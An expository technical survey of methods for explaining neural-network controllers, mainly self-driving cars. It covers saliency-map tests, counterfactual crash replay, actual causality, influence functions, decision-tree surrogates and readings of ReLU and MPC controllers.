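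Selvey and colleagues prove that a set of starting facts explains the sequence exactly when, at each step, the facts that follow from that set explain the decision. The solver can therefore check one decision at a time. It can also stop early, because once an action overwrites a fact, the fact's starting value can't affect anything later. They tested the method on four standard puzzles, including one in which a robot carries balls between two rooms. In that puzzle, most explanations contained about a quarter of the input facts. With 14 balls, the plan had 41 actions, and finding the explanation took 1,442 solver calls. Checking the whole sequence at once was 5 to 10 times slower across the puzzles, and it failed on the robot puzzle with more than four balls.

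The solver was still the bottleneck. Ordinary versions of the networks were too large for it, so the team had to train versions with most of their connections removed. The method also assumes that the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows. That assumption fails on a road, where the car's starting state doesn't determine whether the lorry ahead will move off. Causes spread over time need separate treatment.

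### When the inputs are pixels

All of these controllers have a few named inputs. A controller that takes a camera image as input receives perhaps two million pixels, and no single pixel means anything on its own.

This causes problems for each kind of answer. Attribution needs a baseline image, which is often plain black. Integrated gradients computes each pixel's attribution as a multiple of the difference between its actual value and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets zero when the baseline is black. A pedestrian in black clothing could therefore determine the action and hardly show up in the attribution. The smallest change that would alter the action is often too faint for a person to see, because networks can be sensitive to slight changes in many pixels at once. "The car would not have braked if these 3,000 pixels had been slightly lighter" may be true, but it's useless to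 an injured person, and an engineer would learn mainly that the network is fragile.

People usually show pixel attributions as a heat map, a coloured overlay that is brightest where the attribution is largest. Heat maps are quick to compute and look persuasive, and for some years researchers often judged them by eye. Two kinds of test then made researchers trust them less.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explains the network ought to change. Maps of the plain gradient did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. They still showed crisp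 outlines of the object, much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. People found the outlines convincing, so the maps were plausible, but they were not faithful to what the network had learned.

The other kind of test altered the scene. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) studied networks that play Atari games and so act as closed-loop controllers. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores well by opening a tunnel through it. Because heat maps lit up around the tunnel, people had said that the network had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel elsewhere in the wall, the bright region did not reliably follow it. They concluded that heat maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them.

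Later work revised the first of these results and strengthened the second. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures in the random-weights test came from the choice of images and tasks, not from the methods, so passing or failing it is weaker evidence than people first thought. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for networks that are flexible enough, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. In the braking controller with the 0.6 limit, for example, integrated gradients attributes 0.49 out of 0.6 to speed, yet lowering the speed from 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't change the braking at all. Bilodeau and colleagues advised choosing a concrete question and then running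 the network repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it.

### How far proofs scale on images

Some methods look for sufficient sets of pixels by trying random values for the other pixels, but don't prove that the sets are sufficient. Bassan and colleagues (2025) checked two of these methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three standard collections. The best result was for Anchors on handwritten digits, where 25% of the sets were sufficient. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS. A solver can sometimes repair an insufficient set. Falconmore (2022), in *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety*, took sets of words that Anchors had picked to explain how a network classified a review, and computed the smallest addition that made each set sufficient.

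Bassan and colleagues speed up proofs for images by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the largest error this could cause. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on the small network is inconclusive, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. One explanation took an average of 122 seconds for a handwritten digit, 1,180 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 10,235 seconds (nearly three hours) for a German traffic sign. Without merging, the traffic sign took six and a half hours.

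Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, gave up exact answers in most of their method to make it faster. Their program computes an upper bound on how much each pixel could shift the result and frees a batch of pixels if their combined bound is low enough. The set of remaining pixels is still guaranteed to be sufficient but may be larger than necessary. On one small traffic-sign network, their method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 inputs in the set, while an earlier exact method took 185 seconds and left 338.

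They then tried a deeper network with five convolutional layers, again on CIFAR-10. The exact method ran out of time or memory. The approximate one freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, so more than half the image stayed in the explanation. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes, since no pixel could vary by more than 2/255 of its range, and the developers had trained this network to resist changes of that size. The braking example had a similar limit, with no input moving by more than 0.05. Such a guarantee shows that the label is stable under faint noise, but someone who asks whether the car braked for the cyclist wants to know what it would have done without the cyclist there.

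A 1920 by 1080 camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels as these images, and driving networks are far larger than these classifiers, so proofs of this kind are far from practical for end-to-end controllers. A proof for a single step looks much more realistic for a small network with named inputs, like the satellite's. But the satellite's network has three times as many hidden neurons as the TurtleBot network, and someone would have to choose a tolerance for its torque commands.

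With images, an investigator can learn more by changing objects instead of pixels. They can erase the cyclist from the recorded frames, fill in the road behind, and re-run the network to see whether it still brakes. If it does, the cyclist was not necessary for the braking. A blurred patch left by the edit might also make the network brake, so the investigator should apply the same edit to an empty stretch of road as a control. In a car with separate perception and planning, the investigator can delete the cyclist from the planner's list of objects. This avoids editing images, but it doesn't explain why the perception system put a cyclist on the list.

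## Tracing an event back through time and training data

Erasing the cyclist from a recorded frame shows what the controller would have done at that moment without the cyclist, but after a crash that is often the wrong moment to examine. Suppose the car from the first example is travelling at 20 m/s with a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead, and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 15 metres, or 0.75 seconds. If the network waits 1.5 seconds and then brakes as hard as it can, the car hits the lorry at about 15.5 m/s. In the last half-second before impact, the network is responding correctly to the right inputs, so it is more useful to explain why it wasn't braking at 0.75 seconds, when braking could still have prevented the crash.

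The Tempe crash had the same pattern, since gentle braking a few seconds earlier would have prevented it. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests how driving networks react to objects inserted into their path, gives an idea of how quickly it becomes too late to brake. With a look-ahead of half a second, 22% of the samples from one data set and 28% from another had collisions that no constant braking up to 8 m/s² could prevent. At longer look-aheads there were no such cases.

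### Replaying the event with one thing changed

An engineer whose re-run matches the recording can look for the decisive moment by counterfactual replay:

1. Set the simulator to the recorded situation at some time before the crash, and check that the unchanged controller still crashes.
2. Change one thing, such as the car's action, a planner setting or the label on an object.
3. Run the controller and the traffic forward together.
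4. Note whether the crash still happens, then repeat from an earlier starting time.

The latest start from which some action avoids the crash is the point at which the last safe option disappeared.

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) sorted simulated crashes at junctions into avoidable and unavoidable ones. They rewound each crash by the car's minimum reaction time and reran it, either with other settings for the same planner or with a separate policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated chance of collision. If the new run avoided the crash, they counted the original crash as avoidable. They kept the rewind short because an earlier restart could change the whole run. However, this means a crash can count as unavoidable even though the planner's action two seconds earlier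 removed the last chance to avoid it.

In that simulator, every other vehicle had its own policy and could respond to the change. A recording of real traffic contains only what the other drivers did, so the simplest way to simulate them is to move them along their recorded paths, whatever the car does. If the car now brakes earlier, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ReactSim-Bench*, using 2,636 scenarios where the car departs from its recorded path, and at least one other road user collided with it in 83% of them. They chose scenarios that would create conflicts, so this isn't a typical rate. But they also chose conflicts that the other road users could reasonably avoid, so many of the collisions result more from the simulated road users' failure to react than from the car's new action.

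The alternative is to simulate drivers who react, but then the result depends on how they react. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hagedorn and colleagues replaced simple rule-based drivers with learned ones. The planners looked worse with the learned drivers, and their ranking changed. There is no agreed standard for choosing a driver model. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that matching the statistics of real traffic is a different goal from reacting plausibly to a changed action.

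Nobody can check the simulated reactions against a recording, because the changed action never happened. *ReactDrive* (2026) therefore asked people to compare its reactions with those of other systems, and they preferred its reactions in 96% of comparisons. That makes the reactions plausible, but it doesn't show what the particular driver in the next lane would have done. An investigator can at least repeat the replay with an attentive driver, a slow one and one who never reacts. If the conclusion changes, the report should state which assumption it depends on.

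Some developers now use world models for replay. These are networks that generate the video a car's camera would record after a given action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that such models often answer a different question. Suppose a car came out of a side street during the recording, and we ask what the camera would have seen if our car had accelerated. The usual method supplies the video up to the change, H, and the new action, a′, but leaves out the rest of the recording, F⁺. It therefore samples from the first of these distributions instead of the second:

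p(Y | H, a′)  versus  p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺)

where Y is the generated video and Yₐ′ is what would have followed action a′ in this particular episode. The model has no evidence that a car was waiting in the side street, so it may generate an empty one. A proper counterfactual takes three steps: infer the hidden facts from the whole recording, replace the action, and predict forward from those facts.

They measured the problem on 186 cases in the CARLA driving simulator, where they could rerun the same world with the other action. They scored each video on a scale from 0, if it matched a run without the event, to 1, if it matched the true alternative. Two world models averaged 0.38 and 0.31. Copying the recorded evidence into the new camera view raised these averages to 0.70 and 0.67. The videos cover only about a second after the change, and the other vehicles follow scripts, so the experiment does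 not address how other drivers would react.

### When either of two causes would have been enough

Replay usually relies on the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a car stops at a junction where the light is red and a pedestrian is on the crossing. It would still have stopped if only one of them had been present, so by this test neither caused it to stop.

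The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases, called actual causality. In Halpern's later version, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Some change to X would have changed the outcome, if necessary with certain other facts held as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

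At the junction, the red light and the pedestrian together meet all three conditions, so each is part of the cause. Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, which is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the fact. The light and the pedestrian each get 1/2, while a fact that was decisive by itself gets 1.

The clause about holding other facts fixed handles cases with a backup. Suppose the planner braked, and the safety layer would have braked a tenth of a second later if the planner hadn't. The car would have braked either way, so the but-for test fails again. But the safety layer did not act. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the planner's command, the car doesn't brake, so the planner's command was the cause.

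### Which obstacles caused the crash

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated car. In its simulator, LiteRacer, a neural network uses lidar scans to steer the car along a track with round obstacles. The paper explains a crash by searching for a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash on an otherwise empty track.

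An obstacle is a candidate cause only if the car observed it before crashing, since an obstacle further along the track can't have affected the car's actions. The shape of the track stays fixed while obstacles are removed. The remaining obstacles explain the crash only if the car still hits the same obstacle. In one example, the car crashes in a different place after an obstacle is removed, so the remaining obstacles don't explain the original crash.

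These sets are weaker than the sufficient sets described earlier, because the tests leave out the other obstacles, and putting one back might prevent the crash. But each test simulates the whole drive, so the method can identify an early obstacle that put the car on a bad path long before the crash.

The team compared two search algorithms. The exhaustive one tries every combination of observed obstacles, so each extra obstacle doubles the work. The other first removes random groups of obstacles in 100 to 300 trial runs and records which removals change the crash. It uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, most responsible first, until the original crash happens again. An optional final step tries every subset of the resulting set to remove unneeded obstacles.

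They tested both on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulation runs per crash, including the trial runs and the final step.

| Obstacles | Exhaustive | Guided, 100 trials | Guided, 200 trials | Guided, 300 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

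With 200 trials, the guided search needed about two-thirds fewer runs than the exhaustive search at 12 and 15 obstacles, and its sets were just as small. With six obstacles, it wasn't worth using. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* repeats the team's claim of "orders of magnitude" less computation, which the table doesn't support. The search came closest to that claim without its final step, when it took 109 runs instead of 1,152 at 15 obstacles, but those sets had a median of 9.5 obstacles when three were enough.

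A set of obstacles that reproduces a crash may not show how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 also reproduce it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so they form what the paper calls a necessary explanation, a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome. An engineer needs sets that reproduce the crash to create more examples of the failure for testing, and necessary explanations to prevent it.

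Removing obstacle 6, the one the car hits, would also prevent this crash, but that is hardly informative, so the experiments kept the struck obstacle in place. They used LiteRacer and a more detailed simulator, MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive one on every track, with reductions ranging from about 5% (324 runs instead of 340) to 78% (97 instead of 447). Yaacov and colleagues then used the necessary sets to find small shifts in the obstacles that avoid the crash. These shifts were smaller than those from two other methods in nearly every setting. However, removing a necessary set is only guaranteed to prevent the original crash, so the car might still hit something else.

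A companion paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), considers how far each obstacle has to move to change the outcome. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles avoids the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. The new measure is 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that alters the outcome. It gives estimates from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belong to the three obstacles that reproduce the crash by themselves. This ranking is more useful, but it depends on the choice of distance measure, as does the smallest change to a network's inputs.

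In all three papers, the obstacles stand still and the simulator gives the same result every time. On a road, removing a parked van would also change what other drivers do, which brings back the problem of simulating them. These models also allow only objects in the scene as causes. To test whether the car's own speed ten seconds earlier mattered, an engineer would have to add it as a variable or use replay instead.

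### From the crash to the training data

The obstacles explain why this network crashed on this track, but another network might have driven past them. An engineer who wants to repair the controller also has to ask why training produced this policy. The direct method is to leave out one training example, train again and see what changes, but that is far too slow for thousands of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

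I(z, Q) = −∇Q(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained weights, z is a training example and ℓ is the network's error on it. Q is the quantity we want to explain, such as the braking in a particular situation. The gradients ∇ℓ and ∇Q show how the error and Q change as each weight changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from θ̂. A positive influence I means that giving z more weight in training would raise Q. Removing z from a training set of M examples changes Q by roughly −I/M.

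Suppose four drivers brake at 6, 6, 6 and 2 m/s² in the same situation, and a one-weight controller learns the average, 5. With half the squared difference as the error, H is 1 and the influence of the fourth driver on the braking is 2 − 5 = −3. The formula predicts that removing this driver would raise the braking by 3/4, to 5.75 m/s². Retraining without the fourth driver would give 6. The estimate has the right direction and about the right size, but it is an approximation even here. In a real network, H is so large that software has to approximate it too.

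Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, adapted the method to controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations. An ordinary influence function explains the error on a single prediction, while an engineer usually wants to know why a whole run broke a safety limit. Their first score therefore replaces Q with a penalty for approaching or exceeding the limits:

Q = Σₜ Σₖ (1/β) log(1 + exp(β gₖ(xₜ)))

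where gₖ(xₜ) is above zero when the state at step t exceeds limit k, and β sets how sharply the penalty rises near the limit. The second score adds up the influence on the errors along a run, with slightly more weight on early steps because their effects accumulate. The third also multiplies each step's weight by how much a small disturbance at the start of the run could have grown by then, given the physics and the controller's own reactions. This is how closed-loop behaviour enters the calculation, and it requires a model of the physics. It is an odd choice of weight, though, since the damage from an error at step t depends on how disturbances grow after t. The final score is the average of all three, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

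The team trained small networks on 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, flying a quadrotor in a figure of eight, keeping rooms between 20 and 26 °C, and running a chemical reactor. They spoiled 5% to 20% of the demonstrations and measured the chance that the scores ranked a random spoiled demonstration above a random good one. Guessing would give 0.5. With 10% spoiled, the combined score achieved 1.00 on the pendulum task and 0.92 on the room temperature task, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for standard influence functions.

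Li and colleagues count 18 wins over the standard method in 24 settings, though the averages in their table give 20 wins, three ties and one loss. These wins are weak evidence, because the standard method scored below 0.5 in 11 of the 24 settings and the paper's only other baseline for tracing training data is random scores. Each result also averages only three runs. Several quadrotor results are 0.67 ± 0.47, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The method looks promising for finding bad demonstrations in a small data set, but the experiments don't show that it would work on a driving network with millions of examples. It also can't identify missing examples, as would be needed if a car hit someone because its training data contained nobody crossing away from a crosswalk.

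### Causes and legal responsibility

People can mistake "degree of responsibility" for legal responsibility. A badly parked van can have a degree of responsibility of 1 for a crash, and so can the pedestrian whom the car hits. Legal responsibility usually depends on whether someone failed in a duty to others, which these calculations don't include. Similarly, a high influence score might identify the training demonstration that taught a car to brake late, but it can't establish who accepted that demonstration or whether a reasonable check would have caught it.

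A collision in Santa Monica shows how much the result of a replay depends on where it starts. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had come out from behind an SUV near an elementary school, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

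This comparison starts when the child appears, so it takes the approach speed as given. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding, because school zones have a 15 mph limit. A rough calculation suggests that a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, if it had braked equally hard from the same distance. Equally hard braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. Rounding in Waymo's figures doesn't change this result, because even slowing from 16.5 to 6 mph reduces it by 236.

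The car could therefore have been going too fast even if Waymo's comparison is correct. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether the car used appropriate caution, including how it should behave around schools at drop-off time. A simulator can estimate the outcome for any approach speed, but the investigators have to decide which speed was appropriate.

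## Describing a controller by a simpler, readable policy

Replays and attributions explain one action or one crash at a time, but an engineer or certifier who wants to know whether a car approaches every school too fast needs a description of the whole policy. The usual approach is to fit a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate, that imitates the network. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests such as "is the gap below 20 metres?" with an action at the end of every path.

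### How to build a surrogate

The simplest method is to run the network, record the situation and the action at every step, and fit a tree to the records. In a closed loop this has a weakness. If the tree brakes slightly late, the car gets closer to the lorry than the network ever let it get. The records contain no examples from there, so the tree's next error may be larger. An algorithm called DAGGER deals with this by collecting data where the tree itself leads:

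1. Run the network, record what it does, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree, and compute at each step what the network would have done instead.
3. Add these situations and the network's actions to the records, and fit a new tree.
4. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weighting and called the result VIPER. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the records so that a situation s appears in proportion to

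w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the system first takes action a and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by making the worst possible mistake in s. If that loss is 1 point on an empty road and 100 points behind a stopped lorry, a record from behind the lorry is 100 times as likely to enter the data.

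VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that won every point in the video game Pong, as the original network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Recent work therefore often prunes the tree after fitting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches step by step and compares the trees before and after each cut.

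A large tree is better at explaining single actions than at describing the whole policy, even though it was built to describe the policy. Anyone can trace the path through a 769-node tree that led to a particular action, and that path may have only a dozen tests. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through a deep tree in their head.

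### What fidelity measures

The standard measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of situations in which it outputs the same action as the network:

fidelity = (number of situations where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of situations tested)

where π̂ is the surrogate. A fidelity of 98% sounds high. Over 10,000 moments, which is about 17 minutes of driving at ten decisions a second, it leaves 200 disagreements. Suppose the drive includes 20 seconds of emergencies, or 200 moments. A surrogate that copies the network perfectly in ordinary driving but never brakes hard would score 98% while being wrong in every emergency. A surrogate with 200 trivial errors on an empty road would get the same score.

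Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy with higher fidelity can earn less reward. In their example, an agent has to walk left along a corridor and turn off at one point to reach the main reward. With a time limit of 300 steps, a policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy on only one step, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees on all steps but one, yet it reaches another reward worth almost as much as the main one.

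Farooq and Iqbal (2026) examine a more realistic case in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Their networks steer simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. With five drones, the trees contained about 1,800 tests each and reached an average fidelity of 97.9% on 20,000 decisions not used to build them. Limiting the trees to 10 levels instead of 15 cut fidelity to 91.2%, while allowing 20 levels raised it only to 98.3% and more than doubled the number of tests. Trees that used only the drones' 14 raw measurements reached 78.2%. The remaining improvement came from adding features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and summaries of the messages received.

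Farooq and Iqbal also checked where the disagreements occurred, which few reports of fidelity do. About 68% were in crowded areas, and only 7% were within two grid squares of another drone, where a collision was possible. How reassuring the 7% is depends on how much time the drones spend that close together. If they spend 2% of their time there, the tree disagrees with the controller more often near a possible collision than elsewhere.

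They then tried to carry a safety result over from the tree to the network. If the two disagree on a share ε of decisions and a run lasts H steps, the worst case is

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε

where p is the chance of a collision. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the limit is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a risk below their 1% threshold this way, the tree and the network could disagree only about once in 29,000 decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly for 10,000 runs and found collisions in 0.2% of them, against 0.3% predicted from the trees. This is decent evidence that the networks were safe in that simulation, but it would be just as good without the trees.

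### When the action is a quantity

Braking and steering commands vary continuously, so a tree rarely matches a network exactly, and researchers measure the average error instead. The average error can mislead too, because a tree has a limited number of outputs and jumps between them. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, fitted a shallow tree to a network that balances a pendulum. The tree performed as well as the network, but it switched the motor abruptly back and forth, which left the pendulum swinging slightly. Someone who took the tree as a description of the network would expect jerky movements that the network doesn't make.

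Fuzzy rules avoid the jumps. A rule might read "if the pendulum's speed is neutral and its angle is positive, push with a force of 2,563", and a situation can match several rules to different degrees. The output is a weighted average of what the matching rules recommend. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, fit such rules in three stages. They first match the controller's actions near a chosen starting state, then add examples from the full range of states. Finally, they simulate the controller and the surrogate from the same start and penalise the difference between the two runs:

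L = (1 − Σλ_d) × (error in actions) + Σλ_d × (error in state d over the run)

where λ_d sets how much each state variable counts. The table shows average errors over 50 starting states of a pendulum.

| Surrogate | Error in force | Error in angle over the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to the full range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Stage 1: fitted near the starting state | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Stage 2: full range added | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
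| Stage 3: runs compared | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Stage 1 cut the error in force by a factor of 20 compared with the first row, yet the pendulum's motion was no closer to the original. Stage 2 made the forces near the start less accurate and the motion about seven times more accurate, because the pendulum soon leaves the region where it started. For a controller, then, a surrogate's error on single actions says little until someone has also run it in the loop. (The pendulum's controller was itself built from fuzzy rules, which probably made it easier to imitate than a neural network.)

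The second test used a neural network that drives a Turtlebot, the kind of wheeled robot that Bassan and colleagues simulated. On four maps, the fuzzy surrogate accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME's local linear fits. The surrogate's importance scores for the inputs also correlated better with the inputs' estimated effects, at 0.61 to 0.67 against 0.54 to 0.59 for SHAP, although the scores varied a lot between situations. But Yin and colleagues explained only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, so the rules can help explain why the robot turned sharply but not why it turned left rather than right.

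### Deploying the readable policy instead

If a readable policy performs as well as the network, it could replace the network. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A surrogate that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, so a surrogate used alongside a network must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time and nobody knows when, people can trust neither the explanation nor the network.

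Rudin adds that a surrogate can match every output and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race, even though the model never used race. Similarly, if the brake lights of the car ahead nearly always come on when the gap shrinks, a tree imitating a driving network might test for brake lights although the network responds only to the gap. The tree would have high fidelity but give the wrong reason. This problem disappears if the tree itself drives the car, because the test for brake lights is then the reason for the car's actions.

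In the VIPER experiments, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong. A solver found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, although the original network did not fail in that case. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed this fault to the network. But the tree was easy to repair for use as the controller itself. The team added one test at the top, ran the solver again, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. They had no comparable way to rule out other faults in the network.

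A readable policy needs readable inputs. A tree that takes a camera image as input would contain tests such as "is pixel 812,040 darker than 0.3?", which explain nothing. The network that the Pong tree imitated took images, but the tree itself used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which something else had to extract first. Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones is about data with meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy.

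A readable policy loses more performance on some tasks than on others. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), even a linear formula did about as well as a network at Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to escape a valley. Small errors do little harm in that task. Half-cheetah, in the table below, is a simulated running robot.

| Task | Readable policy | Network's result | Readable policy's result |
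| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 out of 21 | 21 out of 21 |
| Half-cheetah (Bastani and colleagues) | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,189 points | 4,014 points |
| Drones finding all targets (Farooq and Iqbal) | Trees, about 1,800 tests each | 48.2% of runs | 43.8% of runs (estimated) |
| Pendulum (Al-Tamari and Kadour) | Shallow tree | Balances | Balances, with rapid switching |
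| Mountain Car (*So, Tell Me About Your Policy*) | Linear formula | Escapes | Comparable |

On tasks with a few named inputs, the simpler policy often performs almost as well as the network, but on harder tasks it is difficult to read. None of these experiments replaces a camera-based driving network, so they don't show how much performance an end-to-end car would lose. Rudin's argument is strongest for small controllers like the satellite's and for planners that already receive a list of objects. Even in those systems, a readable rule can be a bad one. Uber's engineers could read the rule that suppressed emergency braking for one second in the Tempe crash.

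### Reading a ReLU network exactly

Some networks can be read directly, without a surrogate. Once we know which hidden units of a ReLU network output zero, what remains is a single linear formula, and it holds throughout a region of inputs with flat sides. The braking controller with two hidden units is an example:

b = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 0.6), with s = 1.5v − 2g + 0.2y + 0.3

Two units allow four on-off combinations, but the second unit can't be on while the first is off, so there are three regions. Braking is zero when s is at or below 0, equals s between 0 and 0.6, and stays at 0.6 above that. At the moment in question s was 1.0, so the exact explanation is that the controller brakes at 0.6 whenever 1.5v − 2g + 0.2y is at least 0.3. The boundary of this region shows how the speed and the gap mattered, which the gradient could not show because it was zero there.

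Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2025), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, turn this into a procedure for networks that choose among several actions. They run the network on the input and record which units are on, and each unit gives one inequality. They add inequalities requiring the chosen action to score higher than every other action, then use linear programming to remove any that the rest already imply. The remaining inequalities explain why the network chose that action. To explain why it did not choose a particular alternative, they flip one unit at a time to move into neighbouring regions until they reach one where the network chooses that alternative.

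Exploring only neighbouring regions is necessary because the maximum number of regions doubles with each hidden neuron. If the satellite's 192 hidden neurons are ReLUs, the limit is about 6 × 10⁵⁷ regions. Most combinations of active and inactive neurons are impossible or never occur in practice, but Woods and colleagues consider listing every region generally infeasible even for small networks.

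Exact regions can also be hard to read. For the satellite, one region could have up to 192 inequalities before simplification, each with up to 39 terms, and a different region may apply a second later. An engineer could use these inequalities to check exactly how far the inputs can move before the formula changes. But as a description of the policy, they are too long to follow, as is a tree with thousands of nodes.

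### Controllers that solve an optimisation problem

Many controllers in industry compute their actions in a way that supplies part of the explanation. In model predictive control, a program predicts the next few minutes or hours and searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that respects every limit:

minimise Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ) ≤ 0

Here x is the state, u the action, d a forecast of outside influences, ℓ the cost, f the physics and g the limits. The program carries out the first action, then solves the problem again with new measurements.

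The solver also returns a multiplier λ for each limit, which measures how fast the cost would fall if that limit were loosened. A limit with a positive multiplier is active, meaning that it restricts the solution. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with the lorry 40 metres ahead, and the program minimises the square of the braking, subject to stopping in time and never braking harder than 8 m/s². The answer is 5 m/s². The stopping limit has a multiplier of 1.25, so one more metre of road would reduce the cost, which is 25, by about 1.25. The 8 m/s² limit has a multiplier of zero. We can therefore say that the car braked at 5 m/s² because of the distance to the lorry, and that its maximum braking had no effect.

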